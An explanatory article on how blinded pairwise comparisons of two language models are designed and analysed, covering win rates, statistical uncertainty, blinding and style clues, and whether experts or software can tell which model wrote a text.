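# Can expert raters detect differences between two language models? What blinded pairwise comparisons show

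## What is compared when two models answer the same prompts?

A blinded pairwise comparison is a way to find out which of two language models gives better answers. Researchers send the same prompts to both models, show a rater both answers to each prompt without the models' names, and ask which is better. Companies use these comparisons before buying a model, and developers use them to check a new version against the old one.

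Suppose a tax firm is choosing between two models, A and B. It writes 20 prompts, each a question that a client might send, and gives each prompt once to both models. The text a model returns is its output, so each prompt produces a pair of outputs. The rater, an experienced tax adviser, reads the 20 pairs blinded, meaning without knowing which model wrote which output. The adviser prefers A's output on 12 prompts and B's on the other 8.

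The adviser is an expert rater, a person with professional training or experience in the subject of the prompts. A lay rater, often a paid online worker, has no such background. Each of the 20 judgements is one pairwise comparison. The adviser preferred A in 12 of them, so A's preference rate is 60%. If the adviser had found two outputs equally good, that comparison would have been a tie, which the preference rate excludes. The net win rate is A's wins minus B's, divided by all comparisons, including ties. Here it is (12 − 8)/20, or 20%.

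The adviser called no ties, but the choice of measure matters when ties are common. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on how AI companions should use what they remember about a user, compared 400 pairs of outputs. Both outputs in a pair came from the same model, one under a baseline condition and one under a new condition. The raters were model judges, language models standing in for people, and they could answer "cannot distinguish". OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro chose the new condition on 36.5% of pairs and the baseline on 21.3%, and could not distinguish the rest. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 chose the new condition on 50.8% and the baseline on 28.0%. Their net win rates are 7.5 percentage points apart, at 15.3 and 22.8, but their preference rates, which exclude ties, are almost identical, at 63% and 64%.

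Most comparisons of this kind serve a practical decision. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose a model for summarising applications. Each model summarised the same 10 applications, and three reviewers judged the pairs blind. GPT-4o won on 8 of the 10, with 21 of the 30 votes, and the team adopted it. Other studies test whether an altered model is as good as the original, or better. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three lay raters compare 150 pairs of outputs from a model and a retrained version of it. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil model, one author compared two training stages blind on 30 prompts, and no other person rated the model's replies. A company that wants to switch to a cheaper model needs the same kind of test.

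People also turn to raters because much work has no answer key. Older automatic measures score a text by its similarity to a reference text that a person wrote, but an open-ended task has far more good answers than any set of references can include, as Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) explain in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. OpenAI's GDPval test uses work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. According to Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) in *GDPval*, these tasks were too complex to grade automatically, so professionals from each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Their comparisons produced a ranking, which can show which model is best without showing how good it is, a distinction that Gehrmann and colleagues draw. For example, the tax adviser may prefer A's answer on a prompt where both answers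 would get the client fined.

### Different, distinguishable, better

"Is there a difference between A and B?" can mean whether their outputs differ, whether a rater can perceive the difference, or whether one model is better for some stated purpose. People often confuse these questions, and the adviser's 12 out of 20 is mainly evidence about the last.

Two models given the same prompt nearly always produce different text, but so does one model given the same prompt twice, so different wording is no evidence of a different model. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. For each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should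 give identical outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The cause was tiny rounding differences that depended on how many other requests the server was handling at the same moment.

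A rater can perceive a difference between two outputs without preferring either. In GDPval, some outputs could be traced to their source despite the blinding. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert could learn to sort outputs by these marks without having a view on which work was better. A rater can also record a preference without perceiving a difference. If the tax adviser saw no difference between the outputs but felt obliged to pick one each time, the guesses would be recorded as preferences, and a 12 to 8 split could easily occur by chance. An even split wouldn't mean that the adviser saw no difference, because model A might write the clearer letter on ten prompts and model B do the sounder calculation on the other ten, with every choice easy to make.

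For the same reason, "better" has to mean better for a particular purpose. Among the models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. Given the same outputs, a firm that sends its slides straight to clients could reasonably choose Claude Opus 4.1, while a firm that rechecks the layout but not the calculations could reasonably choose GPT-5. If the study's instructions don't specify a purpose, each rater decides on their own.

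### Samples of prompts, outputs and raters

The tax firm wants to know how A and B will handle next year's questions when other advisers read the answers, not just how they did on these 20 prompts. The study therefore aims to estimate the true preference rate, which is the probability that a new rater of the same kind, if they have a preference, will prefer A when shown new outputs from both models on a new prompt of the same kind. The observed 60% is an estimate of that rate, and it depends partly on which prompts, outputs and rater happened to be in the study.

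A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and this source of chance is the easiest to overlook because a reader sees only one output from each model. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and one complained that any single output from model A might equally have come from model B. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, ran each version 100 times on each model, and scored the answers automatically. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, while the choice of model accounted for 41% and 51%. But the 12 models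 ranged from a small open one to the leading systems of late 2025. Between two models of similar strength, differences between runs would account for a larger share of the variance relative to the choice of model.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, ran each benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the scores moved by less than a point between runs. The benchmark whose score moved most had only 100 questions. Results from a set of 20 prompts are unlikely to be as stable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

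Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for tests that score each model separately. Treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A model's score on question *i* is then

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the mean score over *n* questions is

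[Var(*x*) + E(*σ*ᵢ²)] / *n*

where *σ*ᵢ² is the variance of *ε*ᵢ. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the outputs. In Miller's worked example answers are simply right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The terms are then 1/12 and 1/6, so two thirds of the noise comes from the outputs. Collecting two outputs per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. No number of extra outputs can cut it by more than two thirds, since the rest belongs to the questions. Lowering the temperature looks like a cheap way to the same end, but Miller advises against it, because it changes the behaviour under study and can make the variation between questions worse.

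Under the same framework, both models get the same prompts because some questions are hard for every model, and a model that happened to receive more of them would look worse than it is. Using the same questions for both removes that part of the luck. When two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference, by Miller's formula. (The paper's own worked example gives a reduction of a third because of an arithmetic error.) Pairwise comparisons always use shared prompts, since the rater judges two answers to the same prompt against each other.

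Treating the particular prompts as if they were the whole population is a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to tests of language models. For example, two experimenters each choose a set of nouns and a set of verbs and test many people to see which kind of word scores higher on some measure. Both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions, because the results reflect the particular words each experimenter chose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According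 to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Raters also differ from one another, and one rater's judgments can change from day to day. Even a model judge can be inconsistent. In tests for *Agaram 2.5B*, one found 57 of 100 replies usable on one pass, and 46, 49 and 52 of the same replies usable on later passes. GDPval used 220 tasks, three outputs from each model per task, and three experts per output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each against a human professional's work. The tax firm has 20 prompts, one output from each model per prompt, and one adviser.

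### The p-value and the confidence interval

A significance test assesses how easily chance alone could produce a result like 12 out of 20. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, which here means that the true preference rate is 50%. The outputs may still differ, and the adviser may notice, as long as A and B would win equally often in the long run. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) models such a study as a series of independent draws with a fixed probability of favouring one system. Under the null hypothesis, the adviser's 20 judgements are then equivalent to 20 tosses of a fair coin.

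Twenty tosses give 12 or more heads about 25% of the time. A two-sided test also counts 8 heads or fewer, another 25%, because an equally lopsided result for B would have been just as surprising. The sum, about 0.50, is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from an even split as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test are true. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05, which they should set before seeing the data. With 20 judgements and no ties, a result is significant at 0.05 only if at least 15 judgements favour the same model.

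As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.50 therefore does not mean there is a 50% chance that the models are equally good. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this error, along with several others, in every group from students to statisticians.

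The null hypothesis sets the true preference rate at 50%, but the same test works for any other rate. If the true rate were 30%, 12 or more wins out of 20 would be very unlikely. If it were 75%, 12 or fewer would not be surprising. The confidence interval contains the rates that the test does not reject, which are the true values reasonably compatible with the data. For 12 wins out of 20, the exact 95% interval runs from about 36% to about 81%. At the lower end, the probability of 12 or more wins is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the probability of 12 or fewer is also 2.5%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If researchers computed such intervals in many valid studies, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

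Both figures depend on what counts as a separate draw. In the funding-application test, treating the 30 votes as independent judgements gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, under the usual threshold. Treating the 10 applications as the draws, with one majority verdict each, gives about 0.11. The larger figure is safer because the three reviewers of each application read the same two summaries, either of which may have been unusually good or bad by chance. The tax firm's interval accounts for chance variation in the 20 prompts and the outputs, provided the prompts resemble a random sample of clients' questions. However, it describes only this adviser's preferences, and a second adviser's true rate could lie outside it. The p-value does not show whether 20 prompts gave the study much chance of finding a real difference, which is a matter of statistical power, or whether any difference is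 too small to matter, which calls for an equivalence test.

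## How is a blinded expert comparison run?

In the tax firm's comparison, the adviser's 12 to 8 result would partly reflect the test conditions if model A could search the web and B could not, or if A's answer always appeared on the left of the screen. Most steps in a blinded comparison are meant to rule out such explanations, and nearly all of them come before the first judgement.

### Question, criteria and prompts

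A study starts with the decision it will inform. "Which model should draft replies that an adviser will check?" is more useful than "Which model is better?", because raters then know that a muddled explanation matters more than a typing error the adviser would catch anyway. Raters also need defined criteria, which they often don't get. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of 165 papers on generated text in which more than half of the 478 questions about quality lacked a definition, and "fluency" covered 15 different criteria. They also warn against leading questions such as "How much more fluent is A than B?", which suggests that A is more fluent.

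Raters can misunderstand a criterion even when the instructions define it. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, asked 20 people to judge short texts. One criterion was honesty, which the instructions defined as correctness, adherence to the source text, relevance and completeness. In interviews afterwards, 45% of the participants said they had struggled to decide whether a text was honest. They thought of honesty as something emotional and felt they would need to know the author's intent, but the author was a language model. A trial run with a few raters, on prompts that the study won't use, exposes such misunderstandings with little effort.

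The prompts should come from the intended use. The tax firm would draw client emails at random from last year's inbox, including the vague and badly written ones. Clear prompts can make a model look better than it would in practice. In one experiment with GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions. If A handles vague requests better than B, a study that uses only clear ones won't show the difference. A random draw can also miss a rare kind of question where mistakes are expensive, so the firm might set a quota for those and weight the results by how often each kind of question comes up.

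### Generating the outputs

Both models should get the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), the same files, equivalent tools, and comparable settings for temperature and reasoning effort. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in GDPval, more reasoning effort improved GPT-5's results by up to 6.1 percentage points, and a general instruction to check the work and its layout carefully raised the model's win rate by 5 points.

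"Matched" can mean identical settings or the best settings for each model. GDPval used something close to the second. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, which handled files better than the programming interfaces did, and gave OpenAI's models web search, a code-running tool and extra software libraries. A buyer may want this, since it compares the products as customers would use them, but it doesn't show how much of any gap comes from the models and how much from the software around them. A developer testing a new version against an old one needs identical settings.

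The firm should also fix the number of outputs per prompt in advance and use all of them. If a model returns an empty page or omits the attachment, that counts as its output, because the client would have received the same thing. GDPval's graders cited missing files in 7.8% of outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4% of those from GPT-5, so a team that regenerated the failures would have hidden a real difference between the models.

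### Hiding and shuffling

A colleague who will not rate anything gives each output a code, keeps the key, and removes model names from the text, file names and document properties. Whoever briefs the raters shouldn't have the key. In the Fraunhofer study, participants often needed a supervisor to explain the task, and a supervisor who knows which model produced each answer can reveal this unintentionally.

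Software then randomly chooses which answer goes on the left, ideally so that each model is there for half of the prompts. If the adviser tends to pick the left-hand answer when in doubt, that habit helps A and B equally. Each rater should also get the prompts in a different random order, because people tire, and with a single fixed order the tired judgements would all fall on the same prompts. Three of the five people who made side-by-side choices for Popp and colleagues found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed.

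A comparison can allow ties or require the adviser to choose. Requiring a choice captures faint preferences, but it also records guesses, and random guesses pull the preference rate towards 50%. If ties are allowed, a hurried adviser can avoid every hard call, and two advisers may differ on what counts as a tie. A concrete definition helps, such as "I would be equally willing to send either answer to the client". GDPval allowed ties. Another option is to require a choice and then ask whether the preference is strong or slight.

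Raters should also give a reason for each judgement, since the firm can't learn what to fix from a win rate alone. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications, which a model then sorted into categories. Graders cited factual errors in 2% to 3% of outputs from each of four models, while broken formatting ranged from 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 8.2% for Grok 4. An optional comment box yields much less detail. Participants in the Fraunhofer study often filled theirs in only after a reminder, and they said more in interviews.

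### Repeating some items

An expert who sees the same pair again a week later may give a different verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself self-reliability. According to the paper, essay grading and clinical diagnostics routinely report this measure, but it is completely missing from the human ratings in existing language-model benchmarks. The paper's own experiments used language models as judges. When the task was to compare two chatbots' conversations, the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

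A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the adviser has a settled view on every pair but, through inattention or a passing mood, reports the opposite with probability 1 − *p*. The verdicts on a repeated pair then match with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is 68% when *p* is 0.8. If the adviser's settled view favours A on 70% of prompts, the expected preference rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Inconsistency makes the models look closer than the adviser really thinks they are, and without repeated items nobody would know.

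Raters should see some pairs again late in the session, with left and right swapped. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent if the positions stayed the same, but would contradict every earlier choice when they were swapped. The main count should exclude these repeats because they add no new prompts.

Repeating judgements is slow when each one takes an hour. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a consistency check that doesn't require raters to judge any pair twice. A rater who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has been inconsistent somewhere. The check needs at least three outputs for the same prompt, so the tax firm, which had one from each model, couldn't use it. It also works only if the rater keeps to one criterion. Someone who judges two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency can produce circular preferences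 without changing their mind.

A study can also include items whose correct rating is known in advance. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of model judges that favour their own outputs, included deliberately damaged answers and removed any annotator who repeatedly failed to mark them down. Other annotators redid the removed annotators' work. Such items catch careless raters, but passing them doesn't show that a rater can detect subtle differences, because the planted flaws are usually obvious.

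### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first judgement, the firm should write down which result will decide the matter, how it will count ties, when it will stop collecting judgements, when it will exclude a rater, and how large a difference would change its decision. Otherwise it may, perhaps without noticing, make these choices in whatever way gives the more interesting answer. Suppose a team compares two equally good models on ten criteria, as many as the Fraunhofer study used. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It can avoid this by naming one main criterion beforehand or by using a stricter threshold for each test. Few researchers have planned so carefully. In a survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, only 13% of papers on text generation stated their hypotheses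 explicitly.

### Side-by-side choice or scores on a scale?

The adviser could instead have read each output on its own and scored it from 1 to 5, and the firm could then have compared the averages. Scores show how good each model is, as well as which is better. If the averages were 2.1 and 1.8, the firm would learn that neither model was fit to use, while a side-by-side test would show only that A had won. Scoring also makes it easier to add a third model, since the adviser only has to score that model's outputs.

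Rating scales can hide small differences. If a rater thinks both answers are good, both may get a 4, even if the rater consistently prefers one model slightly. Raters also use scales differently, since some give 5s freely and others hardly ever do, and a single rater's standard can drift over a long session. Side-by-side choice largely avoids these problems because the same person judges both outputs at the same moment. However, it doesn't record how much better the preferred output was, and it may draw raters' attention to whatever is easiest to compare, such as length.

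Research before modern chatbots did not settle whether raters should score outputs on a scale or say which output they prefer. Gehrmann and colleagues cite work that found rating scales unintuitive, with low agreement between raters, and recommended preferences instead. They also cite two studies in which the two methods ranked systems very similarly.

The Fraunhofer team compared six methods on the same texts. It picked four models from a public leaderboard of March 2024, ranging from GPT-4 at the top to Luminous Base, a German model, at the bottom. Each model answered one question about a page from the organisation's intranet 20 times, ten times for each of two wordings of the prompt. The researchers kept a good and a bad answer from each model, eight texts in all. They then assigned the 20 participants at random to four groups of five, each using a different method:

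- **Side-by-side choice:** raters compared all 28 possible pairs on ten criteria.
- **Best-worst scaling:** raters saw four texts at a time and picked the best and the worst.
- **Yes-or-no questions:** raters said whether each text met each criterion.
- **Scale scoring:** raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

The other two methods, interviews and written comments, ran alongside these in every group. The overall scores produced the following rankings.

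| Method | Average time | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | 61 minutes | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 minutes | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Scale scoring | 26 minutes | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |

GPT-4 ranked first under every method, but the order of the other three models changed. (Popp and colleagues write that Mistral always came last, but their scores put it second under best-worst scaling.) The changes in order are weak evidence that the method matters, because different people used each method and the lower three models had close average scores (2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 on the five-point scale). Popp and colleagues also say that five raters per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models.

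The choice of answers mattered more than the choice of method. On the five-point scale, GPT-4's good and bad answers scored 3.98 and 3.90, while Luminous's scored 4.22 and 1.40. GPT-4 won because its bad answer scored almost as high as its good one. If raters had seen only each model's good answer, GPT-4 would have come last by three of the four methods.

The study also estimated that comparing the four models with adequate statistical power would take 299 people and about €3,670 with side-by-side choice, but 32 people and about €170 with scale scoring. These estimates are based on results from five people per method, and on texts so uneven that one was little more than the letters A to E. Much of the extra time for side-by-side choice came from pairing every text with every other. The tax firm has two models and one output from each, so it has only one pair per prompt. It could reasonably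 combine the methods by asking the adviser which answer is better, and then whether each is fit to send.

### GDPval's design

GDPval shows how much work the procedure takes at full scale. Professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three rounds of human review. OpenAI used 220 of them, five per occupation, for the published comparisons. These tasks took a professional nearly seven hours each, on average.

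The model produced three outputs for each task, and three graders from the relevant occupation compared each output with the professional's work, with both unlabelled. Each judgement took over an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons per model took roughly a working year of expert time. Partly because grading takes so long, the team also trained a model to grade automatically, though it still recommends using human experts.

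In the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its outputs at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives wins or ties of 84.9% for that model, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and OpenAI's later announcements give no directly comparable figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) reports a variant, GDPval-AA v2, in Elo points, which rate models relative to one another, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval.

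All the win-or-tie figures compare a model with a professional, so they compare two models only indirectly. Suppose that on some task the professional's spreadsheet is mediocre, model A's is excellent and model B's is decent. Both models get a win, although a grader who saw their spreadsheets side by side would choose A's. This will happen more often as models get stronger, and a gap as small as the one between 84.9% and 83.0% is weak evidence of which model experts would prefer in a direct comparison. Adding wins and ties together also hides differences between models. A model with 60% wins and 20% ties gets the same 80% as one with 40% of each, but their net win rates (wins minus losses) against the professional are 40% and 20%.

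### Style and the limits of blinding

GDPval removed model names from file names but left style and content unchanged, and it warns that experts may still have guessed where an output came from. A grader who could spot the machine-made file could favour it or mark it down, even without being able to tell one model from another.

Even after names are removed, an answer's headers, opening and closing are among the best clues to which model wrote it, though they carry little of the content. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and measured how much the models resembled one another. On their scale, 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than repeated answers from a single model, and 0 means they differ as much as answers picked at random from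 all models and prompts. Overall meaning scored 0.91, while the use of headers scored 0.24, the way answers opened 0.12 and the way they closed 0.10.

The adviser can pick up such clues without any prior knowledge of the models. After ten pairs, they may notice that one writer always opens by restating the question and the other always closes by offering more help. A good or bad impression of one writer can then affect every later verdict, which would mean the 20 judgements are no longer independent. Splitting the prompts among several raters, so that each sees only a few, gives them less chance to learn the pattern.

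The firm could also remove the clues by converting everything to plain text, deleting greetings and sign-offs, or having a third model rewrite both answers in one style. But this changes what the adviser is judging. A header can make a long answer usable, a closing line may contain the warning about a filing deadline, and a rewrite can introduce or repair a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggested that layout and visual design had probably swayed GDPval's graders, and that neat formatting can raise ratings even when the content is no better. If so, plain text would have tested the content more fairly, but it would also have removed formatting that clients value in a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

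Whether to remove the models' styles before the comparison should depend on how the answers will be used. A firm that sends answers straight to clients should leave the style in, and one that only copies the figures into its own letters can take it out. With more raters, a firm could show the original pairs to one group and plain-text versions to another. The difference between the two preference rates would show how much presentation contributes, but not whether raters liked the style or recognised the model. The firm could also ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote each answer. Correct guesses are hard to interpret, however, because a rater who expects model A to be stronger may credit it with every answer they liked.

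## Can experts tell two models' outputs apart?

A rater can be good at judging the quality of answers but poor at guessing which model wrote them, or the reverse. Blinded experts have rated some models clearly above others, but there is less evidence on whether they can recognise a model by its writing. Most research on recognition has tested software or asked people to tell AI text from human text.

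### Tests for noticing a difference

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and other products, have standard tests of whether tasters notice any difference. Two of these tests would also work for language models.

In a triangle test, the taster gets three samples, two of one product and one of another, and picks the odd one out. For the tax firm, each prompt would need two outputs from one model and one from the other, shown in random order. An adviser who notices no difference will be right a third of the time, or on about 10 prompts out of 30. The probability of getting at least 15 right by luck is 4.3%, and the probability of getting at least 14 right is 9.0%, so 15 is the lowest score that is significant at the 0.05 threshold. The test is one-sided because only a score above chance counts as evidence that the adviser noticed a difference.

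In an ABX test, the adviser sees output A from one model, output B from another, and output X from one of the two, then says which model wrote X. Guessing is right half the time, so it takes at least 20 correct answers out of 30 to suggest that the adviser can tell the models apart.

Some of the correct answers in either test are luck. If the adviser notices the difference on a share *d* of the prompts and guesses on the rest, the expected share of correct answers in a triangle test is

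*d* + (1 − *d*)/3

which is 50% when *d* is 25%. A score of 15 out of 30 therefore suggests that the adviser noticed a difference on only about a quarter of the prompts.

This test needs more care with text than with food, because two spoonfuls from the same jar taste alike, while two outputs from the same model usually differ in wording. If the firm showed one output twice, anyone could pick the odd one out by matching sentences. If it shows two separate outputs from one model, the adviser has to notice that the other model's output differs from both of them more than they differ from each other.

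Raters in either test don't have to say which output is better, so the tests can detect a difference even when tastes differ. Suppose model A's answers are brief and model B's are detailed, and that 15 of 30 raters like brevity and 15 like detail. The preference rate is 50%, but in a triangle test all 30 raters could pick the odd one out every time. A firm that saw only the preference result might conclude that the models were interchangeable, although every rater had a clear favourite. Asking each rater for a preference on several pairs would reveal the split, because some raters would choose A nearly every time and others would choose B.

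When researchers already know which quality matters, a triangle test is also less sensitive than asking raters about that quality directly. Suppose two models differ only in how complete their answers are. Each model's answers vary in completeness along a bell curve, and the two averages are one standard deviation apart. A rater who judges completeness perfectly, and knows that model B's answers are usually more complete, will pick B's answer from a pair 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. In a triangle test, the same rater will be right only 42% of the time, against 33% by chance, because one of the two answers from the same model is often closer in completeness to the third answer than to its match.

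### Which model wrote this?

Software can identify models by their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 outputs from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 outputs from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. With only two models to choose between, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9% across pairs.

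Formatting explained little of this. In a test with four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when prompts asked for plain text and to 93.0% when they limited answers to 100 words. Stripping the formatting from two models' answers, as the tax firm might, would therefore still leave many clues to which model wrote which. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy ranging from 63.1% to 85.5% for pairs of different-sized models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

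The leading models of late 2026 can do something similar without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models. Other models had to name the writer of each text without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The clues they cited included hedged claims for GPT, spaces around dashes for Claude, and stock phrases for Gemini. Removing the names from two answers is therefore unlikely to blind a model judge if the answers come from two of these companies.

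The same models rarely identified the exact version. Fable 5.2, the most accurate, was right for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It may have too little information about recent models to name them, so this result doesn't show that the versions write alike. A direct test would give raters outputs from two known versions, as ABX does.

Researchers have published few tests in which people name the model, and those few are weak. Sun and colleagues tried to tell two models apart themselves and were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. The article doesn't give the number of texts, which matters because a person who guesses has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 out of 20 right, but only a 0.2% chance of getting at least 65 out of 100.

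In an older test, experts did no better than guessing. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *M4GT-Bench*, asked PhD students and postdocs in language technology to choose among four possible sources for each text, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a human writer. On average they were right 21% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. But they had seen only five labelled examples beforehand, about one per source. They also separated OpenAI's three models by assuming that the newer ones wrote better, which is a poor clue when the models' quality overlaps. The classifier that Sun and colleagues built was also much less accurate with few examples. After training on ten samples, it was right about 40% of the time on the four open models, compared with 96% after full training.

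A more recent study, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), used newer models. Two raters read 40 scientific abstracts beside rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with the models' names hidden and their positions shuffled. The raters noted recurring differences that were regular enough for the researchers to count mechanically afterwards. But they weren't asked which rewrites came from the same model, so the study doesn't show how accurately they could tell the models apart.

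There is therefore little direct evidence on whether an expert can learn to recognise two current models during a normal rating session. The outputs contain clues, and the tax adviser would see 20 pairs, but would get no feedback on which guesses were right.

### Recognising AI text is a different task

Many more studies have tested whether people can tell AI text from human text, but their results don't show whether people can tell two models apart. If both models overuse "crucial" and end on a vaguely hopeful note, those habits may help a reader recognise AI text, but they won't help the reader work out which model wrote it.

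Results on AI text also depend heavily on the reader. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, tested readers on 300 articles, half of them written by AI. Five people who often used language models for writing judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Four people with little or no such experience judged 60. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Russell and colleagues call the five frequent users experts, but they were experts in AI writing rather than in the articles' subjects.

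Even these five did better on some models than on others. One of them, who had never used Claude, caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 80% of those by Claude, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Another caught at least 87% in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. Some of their skill seems to have come from knowing how particular models write, which a person would need to know to tell two models apart.

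Professional knowledge of a subject may not be enough to tell AI text from human text. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read counselling transcripts and marked the ones they thought had an AI therapist. They marked 57% of the transcripts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% of those with the smaller Gemma 3, and 51% of those with a human therapist. The differences were not significant. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 members of the public made 2,318 judgements about news articles and also couldn't reliably tell human articles from those by six models. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5's responses were closer to human ones than GPT-4's were, and harder for people to identify.

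This research shows that recognising a text's source is separate from preferring it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people with experience of language models, each working in their native language. On average they identified the human text 87.6% of the time, but their preferences were evenly split between human and AI text. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's but favoured the model's. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants' ability to tell therapists' answers from AI answers did not predict how highly they rated either.

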